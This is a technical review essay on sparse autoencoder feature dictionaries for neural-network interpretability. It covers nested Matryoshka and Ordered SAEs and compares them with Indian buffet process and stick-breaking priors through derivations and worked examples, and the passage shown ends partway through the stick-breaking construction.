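# Indian buffet and stick-breaking priors as a probabilistic account of nested feature dictionaries

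## What is a feature dictionary, and why put its features in order?

Each layer of a neural network outputs a list of numbers, its *activations*, one per neuron. Researchers build a feature dictionary to work out what those numbers represent. The dictionary is a collection of directions in the space of activations, and a weighted sum of a few of them should approximate any activation vector the layer outputs. If this works, each direction represents something a person can name, such as text in French or the mention of a dog.

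A *feature* is one direction together with the value it takes for each input. The *dictionary* is the full set of directions, and an input's *code* is its list of feature values, most of which are zero. Dictionaries for language models mostly come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that researchers train on the activations of a larger one.

### Neurons and superposition

Reading neurons one at a time is the obvious first approach, but it mostly fails because many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, so no short description fits them. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, add that in some parts of a language model there is little reason to expect features to correspond to individual neurons. One such part is the residual stream, the running vector that every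 layer reads from and adds to.

A neuron can be polysemantic simply because the features are rotated relative to the neurons. If two features lie along the two neuron axes of a plane and we rotate them by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features. The features are still at right angles, so rotating them back undoes the mixing. *Superposition* is more troublesome because the network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of m dimensions can hold at most m mutually perpendicular directions, so some features must overlap, and a reading of one picks up a little of the others.

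*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out the smallest case, in which two features share a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. The features are independent, and each is on (1) with probability p and off (0) otherwise. A decoder that reads a positive h as the first feature and a negative h as the second is wrong only when both are on, which happens with probability p². At p = 0.01, it recovers about 99% of the variance of each feature. A purely linear decoder recovers at most half, however rare the features are. So a layer can hold more features than it has dimensions, provided that few are on at once and the decoder is non-linear.

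### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE builds in both conditions. It has one hidden layer, usually much wider than its input. An encoder turns an activation vector x into a code f(x), and a decoder turns the code back into an approximation of x. With the letters simplified, the two equations that Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, give are:

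f(x) = σ(Ex + a)

x̂ = Df(x) + b

E and D are matrices and a and b are offset vectors, all learned during training. In the first equation, each row of E gives the weights for one sum of the activations, and the function σ sets weak or negative sums to zero to produce the code. In the second equation, each column of D is the direction of one feature, so x̂ is a sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by that feature's value in the code.

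Training makes the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² small. With a wide hidden layer, that alone would be easy and useless, so every SAE also has a way to keep the code sparse. The oldest is an L1 penalty, which adds a multiple of the sum of the feature values to the loss. TopK keeps the K largest values for each input and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK keeps the B × K largest values across a batch of B inputs, which fixes only the average number of active features per input and lets a complicated input use more features than a simple one. This average is called the *L0*. With an L1 penalty, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the values and stretching the directions, with no gain in sparsity, so Cunningham and colleagues hold every direction at length one.

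Cunningham and colleagues found a feature in a small language model that fires almost only on apostrophes, and removing it mainly makes the model less likely to predict a following "s". The wider record of SAEs is mixed. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review two large evaluations in which simple baselines beat SAEs at detecting concepts the researcher had named in advance. In one of the two, baselines also beat SAEs at steering a model towards such a concept. They argue that SAEs are still good at finding concepts nobody had thought to look for. That use depends heavily on the dictionary containing the right features, so its size becomes a problem.

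### The trouble with size

A larger dictionary reconstructs activations better, but it often lacks some of the features in a smaller one. This happens because concepts come in hierarchies, which the sparsity constraint doesn't account for. "Comma" is a *child* of the *parent* "punctuation mark", meaning the child is active only when the parent is. A code that records both uses two active features when one might be enough.

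Bussmann and colleagues describe three distortions that follow.

*Splitting* breaks a general feature into specific ones. For example, separate features for question marks, periods and commas replace a single feature for punctuation marks, so the dictionary no longer has a feature for punctuation in general.

In *absorption*, the general feature remains in the dictionary but stops firing on some of the inputs it should cover. For example, a feature for female names fires on "Mary", "Jane" and "Sarah". Once the dictionary also has a feature for "Lily", the general feature stops firing on "Lily" and becomes a feature for female names except Lily.

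*Composition* fuses features that are independent of each other. Instead of "red" and "triangle", the dictionary has "red triangle".

A short calculation shows why training drifts this way. Let the parent "female name" and the child "Lily" have perpendicular directions p and q of length one, and let the activation for "Lily" be p + q. The true dictionary uses both features at value 1, so two features are active and the L1 penalty is 2. Now replace q with (p + q)/√2. This feature alone, at value √2 (about 1.41), reproduces the activation exactly, so the parent can stay inactive. The reconstruction of "Mary", which uses only p, does not change. The distorted dictionary therefore scores better than the true one, whether the constraint counts active features or adds up their values.

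Composition works in a similar way but takes up more of the dictionary. Ten colours and ten shapes need 20 separate features, or 100 if every combination gets its own. Only a large dictionary has room for all the combinations, which helps explain why these problems grow with dictionary size.

They also occur in trained models. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs of several sizes on a small transformer that had learned from simple children's stories. In an SAE with 300 features, one feature fired on "she", "her", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". Its counterpart in an SAE with 1,000 features did not fire on "Lily", but a new feature fired only on that word. Bussmann and colleagues also cite a finding by Leask and colleagues that when the dictionary doubled in size, only about a third of the features in the larger one represented anything new.

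The usual advice has been to train dictionaries in a range of sizes and evaluate each one. This takes a lot of compute and produces several dictionaries that represent the same concept, such as female names, with different features.

### Dictionaries without an order

If the features were instead sorted with the general ones first, a researcher could train one large dictionary, keep the first few hundred features for a coarse picture, and add later ones for detail. Any *prefix*, meaning the first m features, would be a usable dictionary. Principal component analysis, the standard way to compress data linearly, already ranks its directions by how much variance each one explains, so one can keep any number of them, starting from the top.

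The features of a standard SAE have no meaningful order. Applying the same permutation to the rows of E, the offsets in a, and the columns of D leaves the SAE's function unchanged. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out that two training runs could therefore learn the same features and still have weights that look completely different. Feature 5 in one run has no special relation to feature 5 in another.

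In practice, SAEs trained from different random starting weights differ in more than the order of their features. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in those weights, matched the features of each pair as well as possible, and counted a feature as shared if the match was close in both encoder and decoder. For an SAE with about 131,000 features on the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared. The shared fraction seems to fall considerably as dictionaries grow. In a similar comparison, *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports matches for 91.8% of features in dictionaries of 512, 87.0% at 4,096 and 54.5% at 32,768. The largest dictionaries also allowed twice as many active features per input, which Paulo and Belrose found lowers the overlap by itself, so not all of the drop is due to size.

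This instability may be less serious than the percentages suggest. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the features that reappear from run to run carry most of what matters for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones contribute little individually, and they often reflect a small subspace that every run finds but divides into different features.

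Ordering the features would fix the shuffling. It is much less clear whether it would also determine which features a run finds. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) pursue an order partly in the hope that it would, in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, since every constraint on the solution shrinks the set of equally good ones. Bussmann and colleagues introduced Matryoshka SAEs, which partly order the features by training each of a handful of prefixes to reconstruct the input alone. Wang and colleagues note that this sorts the features into blocks, but the features within a block are still interchangeable.

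Frequency and generality are both natural ways to sort features. The two orders agree within a family, because a child can never be active more often than its parent, but they can differ across families. For example, "comma" is a narrower feature than "legal writing" but far more common in most collections of text, so the two methods could put these features in opposite orders.

### Features from a prior

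Statisticians separately developed models with open-ended lists of features, well before anyone trained an SAE on a language model. *Bayesian nonparametric latent feature models* (Ghahramani, Griffiths and Sollich, 2006) gives the example of patients and their symptoms. The hidden causes include known diseases, genetic and environmental factors, and perhaps diseases nobody has identified yet. Any fixed number of causes would be arbitrary, so the paper allows an unlimited number and assumes that each patient has only a few.

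A model of this kind describes how the data were generated. It first assigns features to each input at random, then combines those features with noise to produce the observations. Gershman and Blei (2011), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Nonparametric Models*, describe inference as working backwards from the observations to the features that probably produced them. The same calculation estimates the number of features in use, so nobody has to choose it beforehand.

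The approach relies on three terms, which can be explained with two features. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a wet lawn. Rain wets the grass and the roof, while a sprinkler wets only the grass. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

The *prior* is what one believes before looking: rain has probability 0.2 and the sprinkler 0.1, each independent of the other. A prior under which features switch on independently in this way is *factorised*. The *likelihood* is the probability of the observation given the features. Let rain add 1 to a wetness reading on both grass and roof, let the sprinkler add 1 on the grass, and let each reading carry Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.5. The *posterior* is what one should believe afterwards. Bayes' rule gives it: multiply prior by likelihood for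 every combination, then divide by the total so that the results sum to one. For a reading of 1 on both surfaces:

| What is on | Prior | Expected reading (grass, roof) | Relative likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.72 | (0, 0) | 0.018 | 0.064 |
| Rain only | 0.18 | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.871 |
| Sprinkler only | 0.08 | (1, 0) | 0.135 | 0.052 |
| Both | 0.02 | (2, 1) | 0.135 | 0.013 |

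Rain is clearly the most likely cause. The same calculation gives the sprinkler a probability of 0.23 from the grass reading alone. Adding the roof reading lowers this to 0.07, although the roof provides no direct evidence about sprinklers. Statisticians call this *explaining away*: rain now accounts for the wet grass, so there is less reason to think the sprinkler was on.

An SAE's encoder has trouble with this step. In the simplest designs, it judges each feature from a single weighted sum of the input. Vafaii and colleagues prove that if a feature's direction overlaps with another's without being parallel to it, as the directions of rain and sprinkler do, no function of one such sum can equal the exact posterior for every input. The exact posterior is also hard to compute because it requires adding up every combination of features. Two features make four combinations, twenty make about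 a million, and real dictionaries have thousands of features.

Going from two features to an unlimited list requires a prior over which inputs have which features. The usual choice is the Indian buffet process, which Griffiths and Ghahramani recommend in *The Indian Buffet Process* (2011) for models with a "potentially infinite array of features".

### Where the two might meet

An ordinary SAE already has a Bayesian interpretation, which Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) set out in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, following Lubana and colleagues. If the noise is Gaussian, the negative log-likelihood is the squared reconstruction error, up to scaling and a constant. If the prior probability of a code falls off exponentially with the sum of its values, the negative log-prior is an L1 penalty. The SAE's loss is the sum of these two terms, so the code with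 the lowest loss has the highest posterior probability. The encoder is a fast way of guessing that code. The SAE returns only one code, with no indication of how close other codes came in posterior probability.

For a nested dictionary, the translation is harder. Its loss counts the same input several times, once for each prefix, and it is far from obvious which prior and likelihood would yield such a sum. Ghahramani and colleagues note that when the data depend on the features through a linear function, reordering the features leaves the likelihood unchanged, so any order in such a model has to come from the prior. In a Matryoshka SAE, the order seems to come from the reconstruction errors, which play the role of the likelihood.

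No published experiment appears to have trained a model with an Indian buffet prior on the activations of a language model, so the evidence has to come from derivations, small worked examples like the wet lawn, and the closest existing experiments. The question is whether a nested dictionary approximates a model with a prior over an unlimited list of features, or is a different kind of object that also happens to order its features.

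## How do nested reconstruction losses order features?

A nested loss is a sum or average of reconstruction errors, each computed from a different prefix of the dictionary. Early features belong to more prefixes than late ones, so they affect more of the errors, and the loss is smallest when the most useful features come first. The loss can also distort the early features, as small worked examples show. Experiments on language models have measured the trade-offs and how consistent the order is across runs.

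### Nested dropout

The method is older than SAEs for language models. In *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout*, Rippel, Gelbart and Adams (2014) trained autoencoders to produce non-sparse codes that a user could cut short at any point, for compressing and searching images. Nested dropout draws a random cut-off m for each example and deletes every unit after the m-th, whereas ordinary dropout switches off random units at each training step. Unit 7 therefore never appears without units 1 to 6. The decoder reconstructs the input from the remaining units, and training reduces the reconstruction error.

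Let L_m be the average squared error when only the first m of n units remain, and w_m the probability of drawing the cut-off m. Over many steps, training minimises

w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + w_nL_n

Now let g_j = L_{j−1} − L_j be the drop in error when unit j joins the others, with L₀ the error before any unit is present. The same sum is then

L₀ − (W₁g₁ + W₂g₂ + … + W_ng_n), where W_j = w_j + w_{j+1} + … + w_n

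W_j is the total weight of the prefixes that contain unit j, so it never increases with j. The loss is therefore lower when the units that reduce reconstruction error most come early. If w_j is zero, W_j equals W_{j+1}, and swapping units j and j+1 doesn't change the loss. Rippel and colleagues derive a similar identity in terms of information.

"Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout" proves that, for a linear decoder, nested dropout recovers the axes of principal component analysis (PCA) in order. Suppose two-dimensional data have variance 4 along one axis and 1 along the other. Any two independent directions reconstruct the data perfectly, so an ordinary linear autoencoder could settle on any pair. When nested dropout keeps only the first unit, a direction at angle φ to the long axis leaves an error of 1 + 3 sin²φ, which is smallest at φ = 0. The first unit must therefore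 lie along the long axis. If the directions must also have unit length and be perpendicular, the second unit must lie along the short axis. The general proof requires those two constraints and a positive probability for every cut-off.

It also relies on a property of PCA that the best m directions are always among the best m + 1, so one solution minimises every L_m in the sum at once. Sparse dictionaries need not have this property.

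Rippel and colleagues drew cut-offs from a geometric distribution, in which each further unit survives with a fixed probability. When that probability is 0.9, the cut-off exceeds 50 about once in 200 draws and reaches 100 or more about three times in 100,000, so late units hardly train. To address this, they used *unit sweeping*, which freezes each unit once it has converged and continues training the rest. They also point out that the cut-off distribution could extend to infinity while keeping a finite mean, which might make it practical to train a model with unlimited units, as in Bayesian nonparametrics, though they did not build such a model.

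### The Matryoshka SAE

Bussmann and colleagues apply nesting to sparse codes and use a handful of prefixes instead of all of them. For an input x, the loss is

L(x) = Σ_{m in M} ‖x − (D_{1:m} f(x)_{1:m} + b)‖² + α L_aux

M is the list of prefix sizes, D_{1:m} contains the first m feature directions, and f(x)_{1:m} contains their values. L_aux is an extra term, weighted by α, that discourages features from becoming permanently inactive.

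Their main experiment uses activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model with about two billion parameters. The dictionary has 65,536 features, and its prefixes contain the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and all 65,536. In each training step, the encoder computes all the feature values once for a batch of 2,048 activation vectors, and BatchTopK keeps the largest across the whole dictionary. Adding the contributions of the first 2,048 features to the offset b gives the first reconstruction and its error. Adding those of the next 4,096 gives the second, and so on through five groups. The five errors are then summed, and all the weights are updated together. Because the encoder runs only once, this takes far less compute than training five SAEs.

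In this design, W_j is 5 for the first 2,048 features, 4 for features 2,049 to 6,144, then 3, then 2, and 1 for the last 34,816. Because W_j is constant within each group, the loss orders the groups but not the features within them.

The earlier "Lily" example, where the activation is p + q ("female name" plus "Lily"), shows the effect of the extra errors when the prefixes have sizes 1 and 2. If the dictionary consists of p and q and both fire, the first feature alone leaves an error of 1 and the two together leave none. If the second feature has absorbed the parent and the first does not fire, the first prefix reconstructs nothing and leaves an error of 2. An ordinary SAE reconstructs "Lily" perfectly in both cases, so only the nested loss penalises the absorption. Bussmann and colleagues also measured much less absorption in trained Matryoshka SAEs than in ordinary ones.

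BatchTopK chooses the active features before the dictionary is cut into prefixes, so no prefix has its own quota of active features. In a smaller Matryoshka SAE, with 36,864 features and an L0 of 32, an average of 22 of the 32 active features came from the first 2,304, which make up one sixteenth of the dictionary.

The prefix sizes can also be random. In a toy experiment, Bussmann and colleagues drew ten sizes for each batch from a distribution that favours short prefixes, and always included the full dictionary. Over many batches, every boundary gets some weight, so W_j falls gradually and even close neighbours are ordered. On Gemma-2-2B, random prefixes did about as well as fixed ones or slightly worse. They may also complicate training across several processors, so the main experiment uses fixed sizes.

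The nested loss makes reconstruction somewhat worse. At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE explains 70% of the variance in the activations, against 72% for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. Some loss is unavoidable if absorption and splitting are efficient ways to use a limited number of active features, since the nested loss discourages them. The gap may matter less than it seems, because when Bussmann and colleagues put the reconstructions back into the language model, its predictions were about as good with either SAE at the higher L0s.

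Varying the number of groups shows the same trade-off. With three groups instead of five, the SAE preserved the model's predictions better but had more absorption. With ten, absorption fell slightly but the predictions became considerably worse.

### A position for every feature

The Ordered SAE of Wang and colleagues returns to the original form of nested dropout and gives every prefix some weight:

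L(x) = w₁‖x − D_{1:1} f(x)_{1:1}‖² + … + w_n‖x − D_{1:n} f(x)_{1:n}‖², with every w_m > 0

The code keeps only its largest values before the cut, as in a Matryoshka SAE. W_j now falls at every step, so no two positions are equivalent.

The first test used synthetic data with a known dictionary of 100 random directions in 80 dimensions. Each input combined five true features, and some features were much more common than others. One metric was the average cosine similarity between each learned feature and the true feature matched to it, which is 1 for a perfect match. Another metric, orderedness, was the rank correlation between the learned order and the true order of frequency, which is 1 when the orders are the same and 0 when they have no relation.

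| Method | Similarity to true features | Orderedness | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 0.479 | 0.016 | 0.026 |
| Matryoshka, fixed prefixes | 0.502 | 0.119 | 0.034 |
| Matryoshka, random prefixes | 0.480 | 0.054 | 0.031 |
| Ordered SAE | 0.814 | 0.734 | 0.007 |

The loss should produce better order, so that advantage is expected. The lower reconstruction error is strange, because an extra constraint should not improve the fit, and it surprised Wang and colleagues too. To reduce the influence of tuning, they ran a second synthetic test with 32 features in 16 dimensions. In this test, the Ordered SAE found the true features about as well as the strongest alternatives, but its reconstruction error was higher. Its orderedness was about 0.5 when the features were almost equally common. The Ordered SAE had better order in both tests, but its large gain in finding the true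 features appeared only in the first.

Wang and colleagues trained dictionaries of 4,096 features on Gemma-2-2B from nine random starting points and compared the order of the features between every pair of runs. For the Ordered SAE, the correlation was almost 0.8. For the Matryoshka SAE with fixed prefixes, it was close to zero over the first 128 features, which formed the first group, and around 0.5 over longer prefixes.

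Over the whole dictionary, the features themselves matched less well between runs in the Ordered SAE than in either Matryoshka variant. The Ordered SAE's early features matched better, but its advantage over random prefixes disappeared between the first 1,024 and 2,048 features. In Pythia-70M, a much smaller language model, that advantage ended at about 128 features, and fixed prefixes gave more stable features than the Ordered SAE.

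Poor training of late features probably explains part of this. When two Ordered SAEs started from the same random weights but trained on different text, their orders agreed almost perfectly. Wang and colleagues suspect that the late features had barely changed from their initial weights. Their language-model experiments did not use unit sweeping, which might have helped. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also cautions that nested training does not guarantee the same useful features in every run or at every level of sparsity.

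### Does the nested loss recover the true dictionary?

Wang and colleagues also state a theorem for the case where every input is an exact, non-negative combination of at most k true features, and no set of 2k or fewer true directions is linearly dependent. According to the theorem, any dictionary with the lowest possible nested loss is the true one, with its features ordered from most to least common.

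A two-feature example contradicts this. It has two equally common inputs, which are unit vectors 30 degrees apart. Each input is a true feature, and a code may use only one feature, so k = 1. The theorem's condition on the directions then requires only that they not be parallel. The two prefixes have equal weight, so the nested loss is the average of L₁ and L₂.

| Dictionary and code | L₁ | L₂ | Nested loss |
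|---|---|---|---|
| True features, each input uses its own | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| True features, both inputs use the first | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| First feature midway, both inputs use it | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.067 |

In the first row, the first prefix does not reconstruct the second feature's input at all, which leaves an error of 1 on half the data. In the last row, each input is 15 degrees from the shared feature and leaves an error of sin² 15° ≈ 0.067, whichever prefix is used. No other dictionary does better, because the loss is at least 0.25 if the inputs use different features, and the midway direction is the best choice if they share one. The dictionary with the lowest nested loss therefore has one blended feature and one idle feature, although the true dictionary reconstructs both inputs perfectly.

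This result does not depend on the two inputs being equally frequent. If one input makes up 60% of the data, the loss is 0.20 for the true dictionary and about 0.064 for the best shared feature. The result does depend on the angle between the features and the weight on each prefix. With equal frequencies and weights, blending gives the lower loss whenever the two features are less than 60 degrees apart. At 30 degrees, the true dictionary wins only if the first prefix has less than about 13% of the total weight.

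The proof depends on a lemma that any dictionary with the lowest nested loss also has the lowest error when all its features are in use. The blend is a counterexample. If the last feature is idle, Wang and colleagues argue in their appendix that removing it would reduce the loss, but removing an idle feature does not change the loss. If the last feature is active, they turn its direction slightly towards a weighted sum of the remaining errors, which they take to be nonzero because neither the errors nor the feature's values are all zero. But the terms of the sum can cancel, and at an optimum the sum can have no component that would improve the direction.

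The theorem also assumes its order. The proof takes the true features to be sorted by frequency and never shows that the learned ones will be. The loss depends on how much error each feature removes. Suppose one feature has value 1 on 60% of inputs, a perpendicular feature has value 3 on 10%, and the two never occur together. Putting the common feature first leaves an average error of 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 for the first prefix. Putting the rare one first leaves 0.6, so the rare feature comes first. For perpendicular features, the nested loss sorts by average squared value, not by frequency or generality.

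The synthetic experiments with 80 dimensions were unlikely to reveal either problem. Most pairs of random directions in 80 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so few are similar enough for blending to reduce the loss. Every feature's values also came from the same distribution, so ranking features by frequency gives the same order as ranking them by squared value.

### Blended features in trained SAEs

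Similar blends occur in practice. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show that an SAE with too few features for its data mixes correlated true features, which they call *hedging*. The true features in their toy models are perpendicular, so the mixing comes from correlation, not from a small angle between the features.

A single parent and child are enough to make an SAE feature mix the two. Suppose the parent appears alone in 30% of inputs and with its child in another 10%, and the SAE has only one feature. If that feature matches the parent exactly, the average error is 0.10, all from the missing child. Tilting the feature about 17 degrees towards the child lowers the error to 0.070. In a similar case, where the parent appears in 25% of inputs and the child in a fifth of those, the calculation gives a child component 0.24 times the size of the parent's. Chanin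 and colleagues trained an SAE on this case and measured a ratio of about a quarter. A stronger L1 penalty did not help, because the child never appears without the parent, so the tilt does not make the feature fire more often.

The first group of a Matryoshka SAE is much like a small SAE. Nesting keeps the parent active when the child is present, but it also lets training lower the loss by mixing some of the child into the parent. Chanin and colleagues conclude that Matryoshka SAEs trade absorption for hedging.

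To measure hedging in language models, they added 64 features to a trained SAE and continued training it alongside an unmodified copy. Old features that had contained parts of the new ones should lose those parts and so move along the new features' directions. They measured hedging as how far the old features moved along these directions, minus how far they would move along random ones. On Gemma-2-2B, hedging was far stronger in SAEs with 4,096 features or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536. The smallest prefix in the experiment of Bussmann and colleagues has 2,048 features, well within the range where hedging was strong.

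Reducing the weight of the early prefixes weakens the pressure to blend features. Absorption and hedging affect a parent's encoder in opposite ways, so the right weight could make them cancel out. In a toy model with one parent and three children, giving the inner prefix a quarter of the full dictionary's weight produced nearly perfect features. For Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues used five prefixes and gave each 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one, so the smallest had about a third of the weight of the largest. These weights did better than equal weights on several measures of feature quality.

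Bussmann and colleagues also tried unequal weights, in proportion to the number of new features in each group, and found more absorption. In their standard five-group design, that rule would give the smallest prefix a seventeenth of the weight of the largest, so the weights may have been too unequal. Chanin and colleagues also show that a single set of weights cannot always suit every family of features. The same problem arises in the two-feature example, where the weight at which blending stops depends on the angle.

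### Sorting an ordinary SAE afterwards

A way to order features with less compute is to train an ordinary SAE, sort its features by importance and keep as many as needed. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (Peter and Søgaard, 2025) compares this with nested training. *Progressive coding* means that any prefix of the code gives a usable reconstruction, which improves as the prefix grows.

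They trained TopK SAEs with up to 65,536 features on an early layer of Gemma-2-2B, and Matryoshka SAEs with prefixes of 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536. For the ordinary SAEs, sorting by average squared value gave better reconstructions than sorting by frequency at every size. This fits the calculation for perpendicular features, although real features overlap.

Nested training still did better than sorting. At every prefix size, the Matryoshka SAE had a lower reconstruction error and preserved more of the language model's predictive accuracy. With all features in use, it performed about as well as an ordinary SAE, though the ordinary SAE's features were easier to interpret. Nested training can change the features, while sorting can only choose among existing ones, and a large ordinary SAE may already have split a general feature into many specific ones.

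Sorting the Matryoshka SAE's features improved its short prefixes further, because the nested loss, with only three groups, had left most of the order undetermined. Peter and Søgaard also drew a prefix size uniformly at random at each step. This worked better than fixed sizes, whereas Bussmann and colleagues had found no benefit from it. The average squared value of the features formed a plateau for each group when sizes were fixed, but was concentrated in the earliest features, without plateaus, when sizes were random.

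The two teams also disagree about whether a prefix can replace a small SAE. Peter and Søgaard found that the first 16,384 features of a large SAE, whether nested or sorted, reconstructed better than an ordinary SAE trained at that size. A smaller sorted SAE, with 32,768 features, did even better when cut to the same length. Bussmann and colleagues found that separately trained SAEs explained more variance than the matching prefixes of a Matryoshka SAE. They gave each small SAE the same L0 as its prefix, while Peter and Søgaard scaled the number of active features with dictionary size, which may explain some of the difference.

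### Nested training in released dictionaries

Google DeepMind used nested training for Gemma Scope 2, its largest public collection of SAEs, which covers every layer of the Gemma 3 language models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. In its December announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) lists the Matryoshka technique among the training methods. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), which tests these SAEs, describes their loss as a weighted sum over prefixes. The encoders use JumpReLU, which sets a feature's value to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature.

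McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) used this order in *Gemma Scope 2* when they trained dictionaries that span several layers. Training these from scratch takes a lot of compute, so they started each one from prefixes of the single-layer SAEs. Different layers often supplied nearly the same feature, so they went through the layers in turn and skipped features that closely resembled ones already chosen.

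Nested training has also spread to vision models. *Mind the Tail* (2026) uses it for all three types of SAE that it trains on the image model DINOv3-B, averaging the errors of ten prefixes. But McDougall and colleagues still list as an open problem whether Matryoshka SAEs help resolve feature splitting.

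## What do the Indian buffet and stick-breaking priors assume about features?

A nested dictionary gets its order from reconstruction errors, while in a Bayesian feature model any order has to come from the prior. The prior also sets how many features to expect and how often each is active. Most of what statisticians know about these priors is mathematical, and their experiments used small sets of images and word counts. We therefore have to calculate whether the priors suit an SAE, using a published SAE result as a rough check.

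### From a fixed list to an unlimited one

Ghahramani and colleagues write the codes as the entry-by-entry product of two matrices. The binary matrix Z has one row per input and one column per feature, with a 1 wherever the input has the feature. The matrix V holds the values. The IBP is a prior on Z alone, so it describes which features are active but not how strongly.

Suppose at first that there are N inputs and only K features. Feature k has a probability π_k of being active, and given these probabilities every entry of Z is an independent coin flip:

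π_k ~ Beta(α/K, 1)

z_ik ~ Bernoulli(π_k)

The first line draws each probability from a beta distribution, a common choice for random numbers between 0 and 1. The second draws a 1 for input i and feature k with probability π_k, and a 0 otherwise. The researcher chooses α, which can be any positive number.

The mean of this beta distribution is α/(K + α), so an input has Kα/(K + α) active features on average (the expected L0). For α = 40, that is 28.6 when K is 100 and 39.98 when K is 65,536. A longer list makes each feature rarer, so the expected L0 approaches α but never exceeds it.

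Most features on a long list are extremely rare. The chance that π_k lies below x is x^(α/K), so the expected number of features above x is K(1 − x^(α/K)), which approaches α ln(1/x) as K grows. With α = 40, about 92 features are active on more than 10% of inputs, another 92 on between 1% and 10%, and another 92 for each further tenfold drop in frequency.

### The buffet

The IBP is the limit of this model as K goes to infinity, after averaging over the unknown probabilities. If m of the first i − 1 inputs have a feature, the next input has it with probability (m + α/K)/(i + α/K), which approaches m/i. Each unused feature is very unlikely to appear, but there are so many that the expected number of new features approaches α/i. The number of new features follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of rare, independent events.

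Griffiths and Ghahramani explain these formulas with a story about an Indian restaurant, where the inputs are customers and the features are dishes on an endless buffet. The first customer takes a Poisson(α) number of dishes. Customer i takes each previously tried dish k with probability m_k/i, where m_k is the number of earlier customers who took it, and then tries a Poisson(α/i) number of new dishes.

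With α = 2, three customers might choose as follows. The fractions are the probabilities of each choice about an existing dish.

| Customer | Dish A | Dish B | Dish C | Mean number of new dishes | Probability of these choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Takes it (new) | Takes it (new) | Not yet tried | 2 | 0.271 |
| 2 | Takes it (1/2) | Leaves it (1/2) | Takes it (new) | 1 | 0.092 |
| 3 | Takes it (2/3) | Leaves it (2/3) | Takes it (1/3) | 2/3 | 0.076 |

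Customer 2's row has probability ½ × ½ × 0.368, where each ½ comes from one of the two existing dishes and 0.368 is the chance that a Poisson count with mean 1 equals 1. Multiplying the probabilities of the three rows gives about 0.0019 for the whole matrix. A fourth customer would take dish A with probability 3/4 and dish B with probability 1/4, so popular dishes tend to stay popular.

Each customer takes a Poisson(α) number of dishes, counting both old and new. The number of different dishes that N customers try is also Poisson, with mean α(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N), or αH_N. H_N grows like the logarithm of N, so new dishes keep appearing, but more and more slowly.

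### Why neither inputs nor features have an order

Suppose the same customers arrive in a different order, with customer 1 last. The first arrival takes A and C, which has probability 0.271. The next takes both and tries nothing new, with probability 0.092. The last takes A, leaves C and tries B as a new dish, with probability 0.076. The product is again 0.0019.

Statisticians call this property *exchangeability*. Informally, it means that the probability of a sequence does not depend on the order of its elements (Orbanz and Roy, 2013, *Bayesian Models of Graphs, Arrays and Other Exchangeable Random Structures*).

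For the buffet, this holds exactly only if we ignore the positions of the dishes. Suppose one customer takes two dishes and another takes only one of them. If the customer with two dishes comes first, the shared dish could be in either column, and each of these two matrices has half the probability of the single matrix that results from the opposite order of arrival. Griffiths and Ghahramani therefore treat matrices that differ only in column order as one object. To write it down, they read each column as a binary number, with the first row as the leading digit, and sort the columns with the largest number on the left. This order is only a convention, and shuffling the inputs can change which column comes first, so a column's position does not show how general or important its feature is.

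Exchangeability also accounts for the missing feature probabilities. De Finetti's theorem, which Orbanz and Roy review, shows that any infinite exchangeable sequence can be generated by first drawing a distribution at random and then drawing every element independently from it. For the IBP, the first step draws an infinite list of features, each with a probability and a direction. Statisticians call this random list a *beta process*. The second step flips the coins for each input. The coins are independent given the probabilities, so the prior is factorised.

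Orbanz and Roy stress that exchangeability is an assumption about the source of the data. It does not hold for consecutive words of a text, since neighboring words usually come from the same document, such as a legal contract. An SAE's loss does not account for this dependence either, because it sums the errors of activation vectors regardless of their positions. Griffiths and Ghahramani describe a variant in which an input's features depend on those of the previous input, which would suit text better.

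### Breaking a stick

We can still get an ordered list from the IBP if we keep the feature probabilities and sort them. In *Stick-breaking Construction for the Indian Buffet Process*, Teh, Görür and Ghahramani found a simple way to generate the sorted list directly.

In the finite model, each probability is below x with chance x^(α/K). The largest of the K probabilities is below x only if all of them are, which has chance (x^(α/K))^K = x^α. This is the Beta(α, 1) distribution, whatever K is. Given the largest probability, the others must lie below it, and the same argument applies on the shorter interval. As K goes to infinity, the ratio of the second-largest to the largest also follows Beta(α, 1), and so does every later ratio. If π_k now stands for the k-th largest probability, the construction is:

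ν_k ~ Beta(α, 1), independently for each k

π_k = ν₁ × ν₂ × … × ν_k

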